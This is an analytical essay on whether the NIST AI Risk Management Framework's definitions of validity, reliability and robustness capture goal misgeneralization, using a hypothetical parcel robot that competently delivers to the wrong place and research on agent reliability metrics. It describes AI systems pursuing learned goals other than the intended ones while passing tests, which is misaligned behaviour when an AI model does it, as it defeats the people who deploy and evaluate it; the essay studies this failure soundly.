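# Validity, reliability and generalization in the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, and the system that pursues the wrong goal well

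## The NIST framework and the problem of a wrongly learned goal

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a guide to recognizing and reducing the risks of artificial intelligence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released version 1.0 in January 2023. The framework's central idea is trustworthiness, which NIST ties partly to whether a system is valid, reliable and able to maintain its performance when circumstances change.

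AI safety researchers have described a failure, called goal misgeneralization, that does not fit neatly into that last test. A trained system can keep all its skill in a new setting but use it to pursue a goal its developers never intended, because that goal happened to be consistent with everything in the training data. NIST wrote its definitions for a much wider range of problems, and it is not obvious whether they cover this one, or under what name.

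### A voluntary guide and its four functions

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to write the framework. The work took 18 months and involved more than 240 organizations from industry, academia, civil society and government, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page. The result, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), is for anyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses AI systems, in any sector. NIST calls these people and organizations "AI actors", a term that covers the engineers who train a model, the specialists who test it and the hospital that runs it.

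NIST describes the framework as voluntary and sets no acceptable level of risk, where risk means the likelihood of an event combined with the severity of its consequences. Each organization decides how much risk it will bear. NIST also leaves it to human judgment within the organization to choose the metrics for trustworthiness and the thresholds that count as good enough. The choice of metrics matters for goal misgeneralization because a system's "level of performance" depends on what is being measured.

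Voluntary guidance can still spread. NIST's main page for the *AI Risk Management Framework* announces a profile on generative AI from July 2024 and an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. Profiles adapt the framework to a particular sector or technology. NIST (2025) also lists a State Department risk profile on AI and human rights, along with Japanese and Arabic translations of the framework. In finance, Data Science & Engineering Experts' *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026) acknowledges that no financial regulator has turned the framework into a rule, but argues that supervisors now expect much of what it contains, including validation and ongoing monitoring. That is a consultancy's reading of the regulators, but it suggests that NIST's vocabulary can shape practice without legal force.

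The practical half of the framework, which NIST calls the Core, consists of four functions:

- Govern sets the policies, lines of responsibility and risk tolerance that apply across the whole organization.
- Map establishes the context of a particular system, including its intended purposes, its users, the settings in which it will run and the harm it might do there.
- Measure is the testing, for which NIST has the collective name TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation).
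- Manage is the response, in which the organization ranks the risks it has found, treats them and keeps watching.

NIST expects most users to begin with Govern and then move to Map, but it allows any order and wants the process repeated throughout a system's life.

Under the Map function, NIST wants organizations to document a system's intended purposes, their goals for the technology, and requirements such as "the system shall respect the privacy of its users". These records describe what people want from the system, which may differ from what it has learned to pursue. An organization can discover the learned goal only by examining the system.

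### Seven characteristics, one of them at the base

NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A trustworthy system is valid and reliable, meaning roughly that it meets the requirements of its intended use and keeps doing so without failure. It is safe, so it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. It is secure and resilient against attacks and unexpected events. It is accountable and transparent, which requires that people who deal with it can get information about it and its outputs. It is explainable and interpretable, so people can find out how it reached a decision and what the decision means. Finally, it is privacy-enhanced and it is fair, with harmful bias managed.

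The framework has a diagram of these characteristics in which "valid and reliable" forms the base and the others rest on it, except for "accountable and transparent", which stands upright alongside because it relates to all the rest. In the caption, NIST calls validity and reliability a necessary condition of trustworthiness. It gives little argument for this, but an example shows why. If a credit-scoring system's scores had nothing to do with whether people repay their loans, a bank would be foolish to rely on it, even if its owners guarded the data perfectly, published every step of the calculation and made sure that no group of applicants fared worse than another. NIST counts "inaccurate but secure, privacy-enhanced, and transparent systems" as undesirable. It also counts accurate but opaque systems as undesirable, so validity and reliability are not sufficient for trustworthiness.

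The diagram is in some tension with the surrounding text. It shows validity and reliability as the base, a necessary condition for trustworthiness, but NIST also tells organizations to balance the characteristics against one another according to context, and notes that all seven rarely apply in every setting. The most natural way to reconcile the two is to apply the balancing only to the characteristics above the base. An organization may give up some interpretability for privacy, for example, but a system that does not do its job is not trustworthy, whatever its other characteristics.

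This is why the question about wrong goals matters. If a system with the wrong goal can pass as valid and reliable, the mistake lies beneath everything else in the diagram, and there is no particular reason to expect a privacy or security check to uncover it. Explainability is a possible exception, because a good enough explanation of why the system acted as it did might expose the goal, if somebody can produce one.

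### The revision, and a change of name

The 2023 text is still in use. NIST calls the framework a living document and planned a formal review no later than 2028. In its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, however, the White House told NIST to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In late August 2026, a notice above the online copy of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) still described the revised version as in progress.

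NIST does not seem to have published a revised text by early December. The financial-services guide, whose publisher last reviewed its sources in mid-October, uses version 1.0, as does a cross-reference in Saxton's *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (2026), checked on November 10. The order need not affect the definitions that matter for goal misgeneralization, which are in section 3.1, "Valid and Reliable". That section mentions none of the three banned topics. The plainest target is a category under Govern on workforce diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST could change more than the White House asked for, since expanded TEVV is the second priority in its roadmap for the framework, and new work on testing might bring new wording.

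NIST's pages, including its AI topic page, have called AI "super intelligence" since autumn 2026 because of an executive order President Trump signed on September 29. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order told every federal agency to change the name but left the legal definition as it was.

### Objectives that are already given

The NIST framework defines an AI system as an engineered or machine-based system that produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of objectives". NIST adapted the wording from a 2019 recommendation of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, and from a 2022 international standard. The definition in US law, which CounselStack's *Definitions* page reprints, specifies that the objectives are "human-defined". The slides for NIST's *Artificial Intelligence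 Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* give a shorter definition that doesn't mention objectives.

The definition in the statute may change. The September order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and consider whether it should replace the current one.

The phrase "given objectives" is exactly right for some software. The programmer of a traditional route planner writes the objective, such as the shortest driving time, into the code, and the program computes a route that serves it. Anyone who can read the code can read the objective. With a system that learns, developers give the objective to a training process, which produces the system. The finished system may or may not pursue the objective used in training. NIST's definition uses the same word, "objectives", for both what developers give to the training process and what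 the finished system pursues.

NIST's definition of AI systems only has to mark out what the framework covers, and the phrase "for a given set of objectives" does that for both route planners and learning systems, so it would be unfair to make too much of the wording. NIST also addresses objectives in its discussion of the Map function, where it observes that early decisions about a system's purposes and objectives can alter the system's behavior and capabilities. But these are still objectives that people choose. The definition does not bring to mind the possibility that people choose good objectives, train a system on exactly those, and still end up with one that pursues something else.

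### How a system comes to learn the wrong goal

Training begins with a model, a program whose behavior depends on a very large number of adjustable values. The developers show the model examples or let it act, and an algorithm scores the result and shifts the values slightly to make better-scoring behavior more likely. This process repeats many times. When a system learns by acting, the score is called the reward.

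The training distribution is the range of situations a system meets during training and how often each occurs. Distribution shift is a difference between those situations and the ones the system meets later. A speech recognizer trained on studio recordings faces a shift when people start using it on the street. NIST recognizes the general problem. It lists several ways AI differs from ordinary software, and one is that training data can change over time, "sometimes significantly and unexpectedly", with effects on the system that are hard to understand.

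Suppose a company trains a robot to carry parcels to the reception desk of an office building. The reward is correct, giving one point whenever a parcel reaches the desk and nothing otherwise. In every training building, the desk is just inside the main entrance. The robot learns quickly and scores perfectly. Then it goes to work in a building with reception on the third floor. It steers around people, opens heavy doors, and sets every parcel down undamaged just inside the main entrance instead of taking it to the desk.

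The entrance was a proxy for the desk, meaning something that matched the intended goal in training but may not match it elsewhere. Training did not correct the mistake because a robot that heads for the desk and a robot that heads for the entrance both earn one point per parcel in the training buildings. Their average rewards are identical, so further training in the same buildings provides no signal that favors one over the other. In the new building, the robot that heads for the desk still earns one point per parcel, while the robot that heads for the entrance earns none.

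A little variety in training would help, though perhaps not much. If one training building in a hundred had its desk upstairs, the robot that heads for the entrance would average 0.99 and the robot that heads for the desk would average 1. That gap is enough to tell them apart in principle, but an organization would overlook it if it had set its threshold for acceptable performance at, say, 95 percent.

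Here the intended goal is delivery to the desk, and the learned goal is delivery to the entrance. "Learned goal" means the goal that best explains what the robot does, and it doesn't imply that the robot wants anything. In goal misgeneralization, a system keeps its capabilities in new conditions but pursues a learned goal that differs from the intended one. Experimenters have produced the same pattern in artificial agents.

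Two other failures resemble this one. If the robot had stalled at the first unfamiliar door and delivered nothing, that would have been a capability failure, because the robot would have become incompetent and achieved no goal at all. If the company had awarded points for parcels left at the entrance, the objective would have been misspecified, and the robot would have learned exactly what it was rewarded for. In the example, the reward was right and the robot is competent, which makes the fault harder to see. Someone checking the system would find nothing wrong with the reward and would see the robot move well and never drop a parcel. Whether the robot counts as valid and reliable depends on the requirements the company wrote down and on how literally one reads NIST's wording.

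## What NIST means by valid, reliable and accurate

Section 3.1 of the framework, "Valid and Reliable", is about 400 words long. In it, NIST defines validation, reliability, accuracy and robustness, quoting an international standard for each, and adds a few sentences of guidance. The definitions are general enough to apply to a water pump as well as a chatbot, so nobody can use them to assess a particular system without first deciding what that system is for.

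A thermostat is a convenient example for the definitions because it is simple and involves no machine learning. Suppose a landlord wants to keep a tenant's bedroom at 20 degrees Celsius. She orders a thermostat that turns the heating on when the air around its sensor falls below 19.5 degrees and off when it rises above 20.5. The installer mounts it in the hallway, beside a radiator. For ten winters the thermostat switches exactly as specified and the hallway stays at 20 degrees, but the bedroom stays at about 16.

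### Validation and verification

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the online copy of this part of the framework, defines validation as "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence" that a product has met "the requirements for a specific intended use or application". The definition comes from ISO 9000:2015, a quality-management standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

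A developer's confidence is not enough, because the evidence must be objective. The use must also be specific, so no system is valid in general, and a model that a bank has validated for car loans still needs validation for mortgages. The word "requirements" brings the system's goal into the definition, and it is up to the organization to write those requirements. If the landlord requires a warm bedroom, a thermometer by the bed is enough to show that the thermostat fails. If she had required only a hallway at 20 degrees, the thermostat would pass even though the tenant would be just as cold.

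Section 3.1 doesn't define verification, one of the terms in TEVV. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing*, an outline published for comment in July 2025, describes verification and validation as types of evaluation with different goals. Verification establishes that a product meets the specifications its developers were building to, and validation establishes that it meets the requirements of its intended use. In NIST's examples, a software provider seeks verification that its AI system matches a client's specifications, while an organization buying an AI system validates that the system meets its business needs. NIST adds that validation, unlike verification, requires insight into the system's user or owner.

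The hallway thermostat passes verification but fails validation, because the landlord wanted a warm bedroom and wrote a specification about the air around a sensor. The parcel robot's company made no such mistake. The reception desk was the goal in both the specification and the reward, but during training the robot learned to head for the entrance. Validation could still reveal this problem, but rereading the specification would not.

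NIST's outline also lists validity and reliability "of a TEVV approach" as separate terms, which describe the test rather than the system being tested. A hallway thermometer that gives consistent readings would be a reliable test, but an invalid test of the bedroom's temperature.

### Reliability and the words "as required"

NIST defines reliability as the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure," over "a given time interval" and "under given conditions". NIST writes that this definition comes from "the same standard" as its definition of validation, which would be ISO 9000, but it cites ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, which is the correct source. NIST's August 2022 draft cites ISO/IEC TS 5723 for the same words and doesn't define validation. NIST added the validation definition in the last months of drafting and probably introduced the error then.

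ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the vocabulary *Trustworthiness* in 2022. Its main definitions come from the two bodies' existing vocabularies and are meant for information technology in general, not for AI, so the neutral word "item" makes sense. A summary of the vocabulary by iTeh, a distributor of standards, includes accuracy, reliability and robustness among the selected characteristics but not validation. That may be why NIST took its definition of validation from ISO 9000.

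The definition of reliability refers to the objective with the words "as required", which can be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, an item performs as required if it does what its specification says, so the thermostat is reliable. On the broad reading, it must do what its use requires, so the thermostat fails every cold night. People who call a device reliable but invalid are using either the narrow reading or the everyday sense of reliable as repeatable, as with a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high. On the broad reading, a device cannot be both reliable and invalid, because if it always does what its use requires, it has met the requirements for that use.

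NIST does not choose between the readings. Its commentary leans toward the broad one, since it describes reliability as a goal for "overall correctness" over a period that can include the system's entire lifetime, and a system that keeps making the same mistake is hardly correct overall. But the commentary also limits reliability to "the conditions of expected use". If the company expects to use the parcel robot only in buildings like those it trained in, every parcel reaches the desk and the robot is reliable. The robot is unreliable only if somebody has listed buildings with reception upstairs among the expected conditions, even though its learned goal is the same in both cases.

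In section 3.1, NIST says that organizations often assess the validity and reliability of a deployed system by ongoing testing or monitoring, to confirm that it "is performing as intended". It adds that they may need human intervention where a system cannot detect or correct errors. The parcel robot would be such a case, because its training gave it no way to recognize a delivery to the entrance as an error. Somebody on the third floor would have to notice that no parcels were arriving.

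### Accuracy, and true values for a system that acts

NIST also takes its definition of accuracy from ISO/IEC TS 5723. Accuracy is how close a system's observations, computations or estimates come to the "true values", or to whatever values people have "accepted as being true". The hallway thermostat is also accurate if it reads 20.0 degrees when a laboratory thermometer beside it reads 20.1, but it doesn't measure the temperature in the bedroom.

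The definition of accuracy suits systems that predict. For example, a program that looks for tumors in scans gives an answer for each patient, and a biopsy can establish the correct one. NIST wants measures of accuracy to include the rates of false positives (healthy patients whom the program flags) and false negatives (sick patients whom it misses), and to consider how people and the system perform together. It also wants evidence that the system is accurate beyond its training conditions, which it calls external validity, and realistic test sets that represent the conditions of expected use. It notes that accuracy and robustness can conflict.

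NIST suggests, as an option, breaking results down by segments of the data. This could help a great deal in detecting a wrong goal. The parcel robot averages 99 percent when one desk in a hundred is upstairs, but a breakdown by building shows 100 percent in 99 buildings and zero in the one with the upstairs desk.

What "true values" could mean is less obvious for an agent, a system that takes actions instead of giving answers. The definition covers observations, computations and estimates, and a delivered parcel is none of these. One could apply it to the estimates an agent makes along the way, such as the robot's estimate of its own position or of the distance to the next door. But these estimates can all be accurate while the robot heads for the wrong place. Accuracy in this sense covers the system's information about the world, but not what the system does with it.

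The usual solution is to decide in advance what counts as finishing the task and compare the agent's result with that. The true value is then an entry in an answer key, which can be wrong. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents on τ-bench, a simulated customer service desk where an agent talks to customers and changes bookings in a database. Cuadron and colleagues had already found errors in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, such as incorrect answers in the key or ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues scored the agents on only the other 26 tasks, accuracy rose significantly for all the agents. The agents also appeared better at judging their own chances of success, because they were no longer penalized for being confident when they were right.

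NIST's phrase "accepted as being true" covers answer keys of this kind. It also means that an agent's accuracy is its closeness to whatever the test's writers accepted, which may not be what the agent's users want.

### From the first drafts to version 1.0

In an earlier discussion paper, *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (October 2021), NIST matched three of its four technical characteristics of AI systems with kinds of validity from the social sciences. Accuracy corresponded to statistical conclusion validity, reliability to construct validity and robustness to external validity. The fourth, resilience or security, had no counterpart. NIST also warned that machine learning methods could not guarantee that a model had captured the causal relationship behind its data.

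The first draft of the framework, dated March 17, 2022, kept much of this. NIST described accuracy as the degree to which a model correctly captures a relationship in its training data. It repeated the warning about causes and told organizations to consider the risks to themselves and to society if the causal relationship a model inferred was not valid. In the overview, NIST wrote that AI systems sometimes do not work as intended because they draw inferences from patterns in data without a true understanding of what causes those patterns.

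This describes the parcel robot fairly well. In its training buildings there was a relationship between parcels at the entrance and points, so by the March definition the robot had learned accurately. But the points were caused by delivery to the desk. An organization that took the warning seriously would have had reason to ask whether the robot had linked points to the entrance or to the desk.

The draft's definition of reliability, "whether a model consistently generates the same results" within acceptable statistical error, was much less helpful. A robot that leaves every parcel at the entrance would meet it, even if the parcels belong somewhere else.

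In the second draft, dated August 18, 2022, NIST replaced both definitions with the wording from ISO/IEC TS 5723 and dropped the passage about causes. It gave no specific reason, saying only that the new draft incorporated feedback. A comment from RAII, an organization that reviewed the March draft, may be relevant. RAII objected that the passage on accuracy assumed a machine learning model, although the framework was supposed to cover a wide range of AI systems. The objection is fair, since a warning about learned relationships doesn't apply to a route planner whose rules a programmer wrote by hand.

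| Text | Accuracy | Reliability | Causes, in the same part of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy, October 2021 | Correctly capturing a relationship in the training data | Output insensitive to small changes in input and free from measurement bias | Warning that methods cannot guarantee a causal relationship |
| First draft, March 2022 | As in 2021 | Consistently generating the same results | Same warning, with advice to consider the risks |
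| Second draft, August 2022 | Closeness to true or accepted values | Performing as required, without failure | Nothing |
| Version 1.0, January 2023 | As in August, with external validity and realistic test sets | As in August | Nothing |

Version 1.0 kept the August definitions and added the one for validation. It also kept the sentence about confirming that a deployed system performs as intended, which dates from the first draft, but changed "audits" to "testing". The January version made a smaller change to the definition of an AI system, removing "human-defined" from the August phrase "human-defined objectives".

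The revision improved the framework's treatment of wrongly learned goals in one way and weakened it in another. "As required" is a better test than "the same results" because it at least refers to what people want. But the warning about causes was the drafts' closest description of how a system learns a proxy for the intended goal. Section 3.1, which defines the terms, now has nothing like it. The Playbook, NIST's companion collection of suggested actions, still covers internal validity, the social-science term for getting the cause right.

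### Measuring the reliability of agents

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University examined whether the engineering definition of reliability can be used for agents built on language models. Classically, reliability is how likely a system is to do its intended job without failing, over a stated period and in stated conditions. This is close to NIST's version, and it assumes that people know what counts as a failure, what demands the system will face and what conditions it will run in. The researchers argue that none of these is settled for agents. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, it may encounter any web page or instruction, and the software around it keeps changing.

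They therefore offer what they call a working operationalization, a set of things one can measure now while the theory catches up. They surveyed practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures kill people, and arrived at four dimensions of reliability with twelve metrics between them:

- Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. For outcomes, the score on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs give 1, and three in five give 0.04.
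- Robustness is how well the agent copes with faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions. The score is its accuracy under the change divided by its normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results, so that it succeeds on about 80 percent of the tasks where it reports 80 percent confidence.
- Safety is one minus the probability that the agent breaks a rule multiplied by the expected severity when it does. Rabanser and colleagues leave this out of the overall score, because an average can hide a rare disaster.

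They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted the 26 sound tasks from τ-bench and 165 from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves browsing the web and handling files. Each agent attempted each task five times. They also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of every instruction, and they made tools fail with a probability of 20 percent.

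Reliability improved only a little over 24 months of releases, much less than accuracy did. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at predicting which tasks they would fail. The study's acknowledged limits include its use of only two benchmarks, which cover a narrow slice of what agents do, and its use of a language model to judge safety violations. It also predates the models released since the summer.

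Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never fails is reliable, but a capable agent that sometimes fails may not be. Two agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. One may fail on the same few tasks every time, which lets its owners find the problem and work around it, while the other fails on different tasks in each run. The parcel robot is of the first kind, which is easier to manage, provided that somebody tests it in the right building.

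But the robot would look very good on these metrics. An agent that fails on all five runs has p = 0 and gets a consistency score of 1, the same as one that always succeeds, because the researchers designed the metrics to be independent of accuracy. The robustness tests change a task only in ways that preserve its meaning, so they would not move the reception desk. The safety score could reveal the problem only if someone had written a rule against leaving parcels unattended. Rabanser and colleagues put value alignment outside the scope of the study and warn that a consistent, robust and well-calibrated agent may be "still pursuing goals misaligned with user intent".

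The same group took its findings to NIST in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a March 31 response to draft guidance on automated benchmark tests. The comment drew on an earlier stage of the work, with 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. The researchers quoted the framework's definition of reliability and pointed out that benchmark tests almost exclusively measure capability. They asked NIST to make reliability a separate evaluation objective alongside capability, with repeated runs, reworded prompts and injected faults. They presented their metrics as a way to put NIST's definition into practice. That is a slightly stronger claim than they make in the paper, where they explain why the classical definition does not transfer directly to agents. The two positions are compatible if the metrics are a first step, as the paper describes them.

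*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey from September, builds on the four dimensions. It adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or retain memory, and recommends measuring an agent's whole course of action instead of only the final result. This would expose an agent that breaks rules on the way to the right outcome, but not the parcel robot in its training buildings, where the path to the entrance is the same as the path to the desk.

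## What NIST means by robust and generalizable

NIST's definition of reliability concerns performance under given conditions. For changing conditions, NIST gives a single definition of "robustness or generalizability": a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance" when it faces "a variety of circumstances". The wording of both definitions comes from ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022). That vocabulary lists robustness, but not generalizability, among the characteristics of trustworthiness, so NIST probably added the second name.

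### The parts of the definition

A hospital that wants to know whether its program for flagging signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays is robust must first decide what counts as "the system". It could be the program alone, or the program together with the radiologist who looks at doubtful scans. Together they may cope with blurred images that the program could not handle alone. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft standard on statistical tests, allows an organization to make the technology itself robust, or to have it detect unusual inputs and hand control to an operator.

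NIST doesn't define "performance" in the phrase "level of performance", and ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), a vocabulary for AI, defines it only as a "measurable result", which could be speed or cost as easily as correctness. There are also several kinds of correctness. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) compare a filter that selects safe videos for children with a system that spots shoplifters. The filter needs high precision, meaning that nearly everything it lets through is harmless, even if it blocks many acceptable videos. The shop may prefer high recall, meaning that the system catches most of the thieves, even if it raises some false alarms. Finding that the filter's recall stayed steady on new videos would therefore show very little about whether children were still safe.

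The word "its" makes the definition relative, because a system only has to maintain its own level of performance, however low. A program that flagged X-rays by tossing a coin would be right half the time in every hospital, and would meet the definition. A robustness result is therefore of little use without a baseline. Tamponi and colleagues assume that developers have already trained and tested the system and established its performance under standard conditions. They then measure how far performance departs from that level, and allow smaller departures where the risks are higher, as in clinical decisions.

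The phrase "variety of circumstances" is vague, since it could refer to a few circumstances or thousands. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that classify medical images. Neural networks are programs that learn by adjusting many numerical connections. In the first study, on kidney cancer, researchers deliberately altered the images to fool the network, using six methods at three strengths each. In the second, on tuberculosis, researchers trained a network on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and tested it on an American collection. Both studies tested robustness, but a good result on one test would be weak evidence of a good result on the other.

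In the tuberculosis study, the standard for a correct answer also changed between datasets. The Shenzhen set contained confirmed cases, while the American labels marked features associated with the disease. A lower score on the American images could therefore reflect the new population, the different standard, or both.

### The robustness gap

The definition can be written as a subtraction. Let M be the measure, a score for how well the system does on a single case. Then:

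robustness gap = average M in familiar conditions − average M in changed conditions

A gap near zero means the system has maintained its performance. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), an overview of ways to assess neural networks, describes the same procedure. Testers apply the measure to a reference dataset and to datasets that represent the change, and judge the system robust if the drop is small enough. The ISO/IEC draft of 2025 adds that testers must set the acceptable drop beforehand. This is sensible because anyone who has already seen the drop can choose a limit just above it.

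In an invented example, the tuberculosis program reads 1,000 scans at the hospital where its developers trained it and 1,000 at a new one. Each batch includes 100 patients with the disease.

| | Familiar hospital | New hospital | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients flagged, out of 100 | 90 | 60 | |
| Healthy patients cleared, out of 900 | 855 | 873 | |
| Accuracy (all correct answers) | 94.5% | 93.3% | 1.2 points |
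| Recall (sick patients flagged) | 90% | 60% | 30 points |

In both calculations M is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Accuracy averages M over all the patients, and recall averages it over only the sick ones. At the new hospital the program misses 30 more sick patients but correctly clears 18 more healthy ones, so it loses only 12 correct answers in 1,000. If the hospital had decided to accept a drop of up to 5 points, the program would be robust by accuracy but far from robust by recall. The results still differ if we divide instead of subtracting, as Rabanser and colleagues do in their study of agents, because the ratio is 0.99 for accuracy and 0.67 for recall.

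The definition doesn't favor either column of arithmetic. The commentary helps a little, since NIST wants the measurement of robustness to take into account that "certain types of failures can cause greater harm". A missed case of tuberculosis is worse than a false alarm, which is a good reason for the hospital to use recall. But the hospital has to make that judgment itself, before it looks at the results.

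Each new hospital also has its own gap, and an average over all of them can hide a terrible one, just as the parcel robot's average hid the upstairs desk. The ISO/IEC draft requires testers to consider each kind of disturbance separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations. A gap can appear even when no individual case is new. The draft's example is a German speech recognizer intended for equal numbers of men and women. If 80 percent of its actual users are men, its overall score may change even though it handles each voice as before.

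### Unanticipated uses and harm to people

NIST adds two sentences of its own after the definition. The first describes robustness as a goal for "appropriate system functionality" in a broad set of conditions, including "uses of AI systems not initially anticipated". This is much broader than validation, which concerns a specific intended use. It also creates a problem for testers, who have to anticipate a use before they can write a test for it.

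The sentence makes more sense as a reason to keep looking for relevant conditions once a system is in service. The ISO/IEC draft describes two ways of finding them. Testers can start from the intended domain and break it down, for example by dividing a driverless car's surroundings into weather, lighting and road conditions. Or they can collect failures from the field and work back to kinds of disturbance they did not know about. Only the second has much chance of revealing an unanticipated use, and it does so only after that use has occurred.

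NIST's second sentence requires the system to "perform exactly as it does under expected uses" and to "perform in ways that minimize potential harms to people" in an unexpected setting. "Exactly" is an odd word, because a driverless car that took an icy bend at the speed it uses on dry asphalt would meet the first requirement. ISO/IEC has a separate term, stability, for output that stays the same when inputs change, and its 2021 overview acknowledges that a system can have either property without the other. NIST presumably means that the system should do its job as well as before, which the definition already requires.

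The clause about harm is a separate requirement from maintaining performance, and a system can meet either one without the other. Suppose a clinic uses the tuberculosis program, which was trained on adults, to read children's scans. The program detects that the images are unlike its training data, gives no verdict, and refers every child to a radiologist. Its accuracy falls from 94.5 percent to zero, so the robustness gap is as large as it could be. But the children are no worse off than if the clinic had never bought the program.

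Suppose the program reads children's scans as accurately as adults', but the clinic has no radiologist and starts treatment based on the program's output alone. The gap is zero, but the harm is greater than before because no doctor catches the errors, and some healthy children take antibiotics for months.

The definition compares a system with its own record, while the harm clause has no baseline. NIST doesn't say how to measure harm or when an organization has minimized it enough. But the clause doesn't depend on the choice of M, so an organization that found only a small gap because it picked a poor measure would still have to ask whether the system was hurting anyone.

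The program that refers children to a radiologist is closer to what NIST calls resilience, which it discusses alongside security. A resilient system may keep functioning through a change or, when necessary, "degrade safely and gracefully". NIST notes that resilience and robustness are related, and they seem to overlap in the harm clause.

### New cases and new conditions

"Generalizable" appears a second time in section 3.1, where NIST says measures of accuracy should have external validity, meaning that they are "generalizable beyond the training conditions". Social scientists use "external validity" for whether a study's findings hold outside the study. A well-run drug trial on healthy young men, for example, may still be a poor guide to the drug's effects on elderly women. For an AI system, training takes the place of the trial. NIST also calls robustness "generalizability", so much the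 same idea appears in both places.

The two passages start from different baselines, though. External validity concerns performance beyond the training conditions, while the commentary on robustness refers to "expected uses", which may be much wider than those conditions. If a company trains its tuberculosis program in Shenzhen to sell it in the United States, American X-rays are outside the training conditions but within the expected use. A test on them is evidence of external validity. Whether it also counts as a test of robustness depends on which conditions one calls familiar, and NIST doesn't specify. The ISO/IEC draft is more specific and distinguishes robustness inside the intended domain, such as a German speech recognizer working with a cheap microphone, from robustness outside it, such as the same recognizer transcribing Austrian speakers.

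Machine-learning researchers often use "generalization" in a narrower sense: a model generalizes if it does well on data it hasn't seen. The standard check, which *No Free Dessert in Machine Learning* calls data splitting, is to hold back part of the data during training and test the model on that part. The held-back cases are new to the model but usually come from the same source as the rest, so both averages in the formula would come from familiar conditions. A program could score very well on this check and still go wrong in a hospital outside Shenzhen.

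*Robustness and Generalization* (2010) proves that, as the amount of data grows, a learning algorithm generalizes if and only if it is "weakly robust". Roughly, this means that the model's average loss (its penalty for errors) is nearly the same on the training sample as on almost any other sample from the same source. The result is precise and useful, but it only covers a change from one batch of patients to another at the same hospital.

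In a conceptual analysis, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) treat robustness as a concept separate from generalization and define it as the stability of some target, such as a model's performance, when something else specific changes. NIST merges the two terms, which has some support in how people use them. Hornischer (2026) observes that robustness in AI usually means immunity to distribution shifts. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* criticizes the prevailing methods because they measure robustness as ordinary generalization, with scores such as accuracy, and without a theoretical justification. Merging the terms probably does little harm as long as nobody presents a good score on held-back data as proof of generalizability in NIST's sense.

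### ISO/IEC's definitions and the question of goals

ISO/IEC's 2021 overview defines robustness almost as NIST does, except that the system must maintain its performance under "any" circumstances. ISO/IEC doesn't apply this literally, and no system could meet it if it did, especially as a note includes hardware failure among the possible circumstances. The same overview rejects "robust to dissimilar inputs" as too vague a goal, because a network might meet it completely or not at all depending on the inputs tested. The 2025 draft keeps "any circumstances" but requires organizations to document the intended domain and the conditions they test. In practice, this makes the requirement much the same as NIST's "variety".

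These details matter more in Europe, where the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of robustness. The Act sets no metrics or thresholds and relies on standards to supply them. Tamponi and colleagues argue that general standards cannot do this alone, and propose additional standards for particular domains.

The 2022 draft of ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems, kept the "level of performance" wording but changed "ability" to "degree". *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) interprets this as an emphasis on measurement. The later version reprinted by arc42, a website on software quality, replaces "performance" with "functional correctness". A note explains that software engineers generally use "performance" for speed and efficiency, while in AI it means how well a system performs "the intended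 tasks". This wording is better than NIST's because it rules out speed or cost as the thing to maintain, and gives people a reason to object when a measure no longer reflects what the system is for.

None of these definitions mentions a goal, though the word appears in the surrounding material. The "robustness goals" in the 2021 overview are the testers' targets. The 2022 ISO/IEC vocabulary defines a task as an action required to achieve a specific goal, so performance on intended tasks indirectly involves a goal. It also defines an autonomous system as one capable of modifying its intended domain of use or its goal without outside intervention. That would cover a system that abandoned the goal it was given, but the parcel robot did not abandon its goal, since it had been heading for the entrance all along.

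ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), a standard on proving mathematically that a network has certain properties, comes closest. It describes an agent that senses its surroundings and acts on them to achieve goals, and explains that a neural network can achieve its goal only if it receives appropriate inputs. This takes the goal as given and treats the inputs as what can go wrong. On this view, a network outside its domain fails because it can no longer achieve its goal, which is a capability failure. The standard does not cover a network that remains just as capable outside its domain but pursues a different goal.

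## Goal misgeneralization: definitions and experiments

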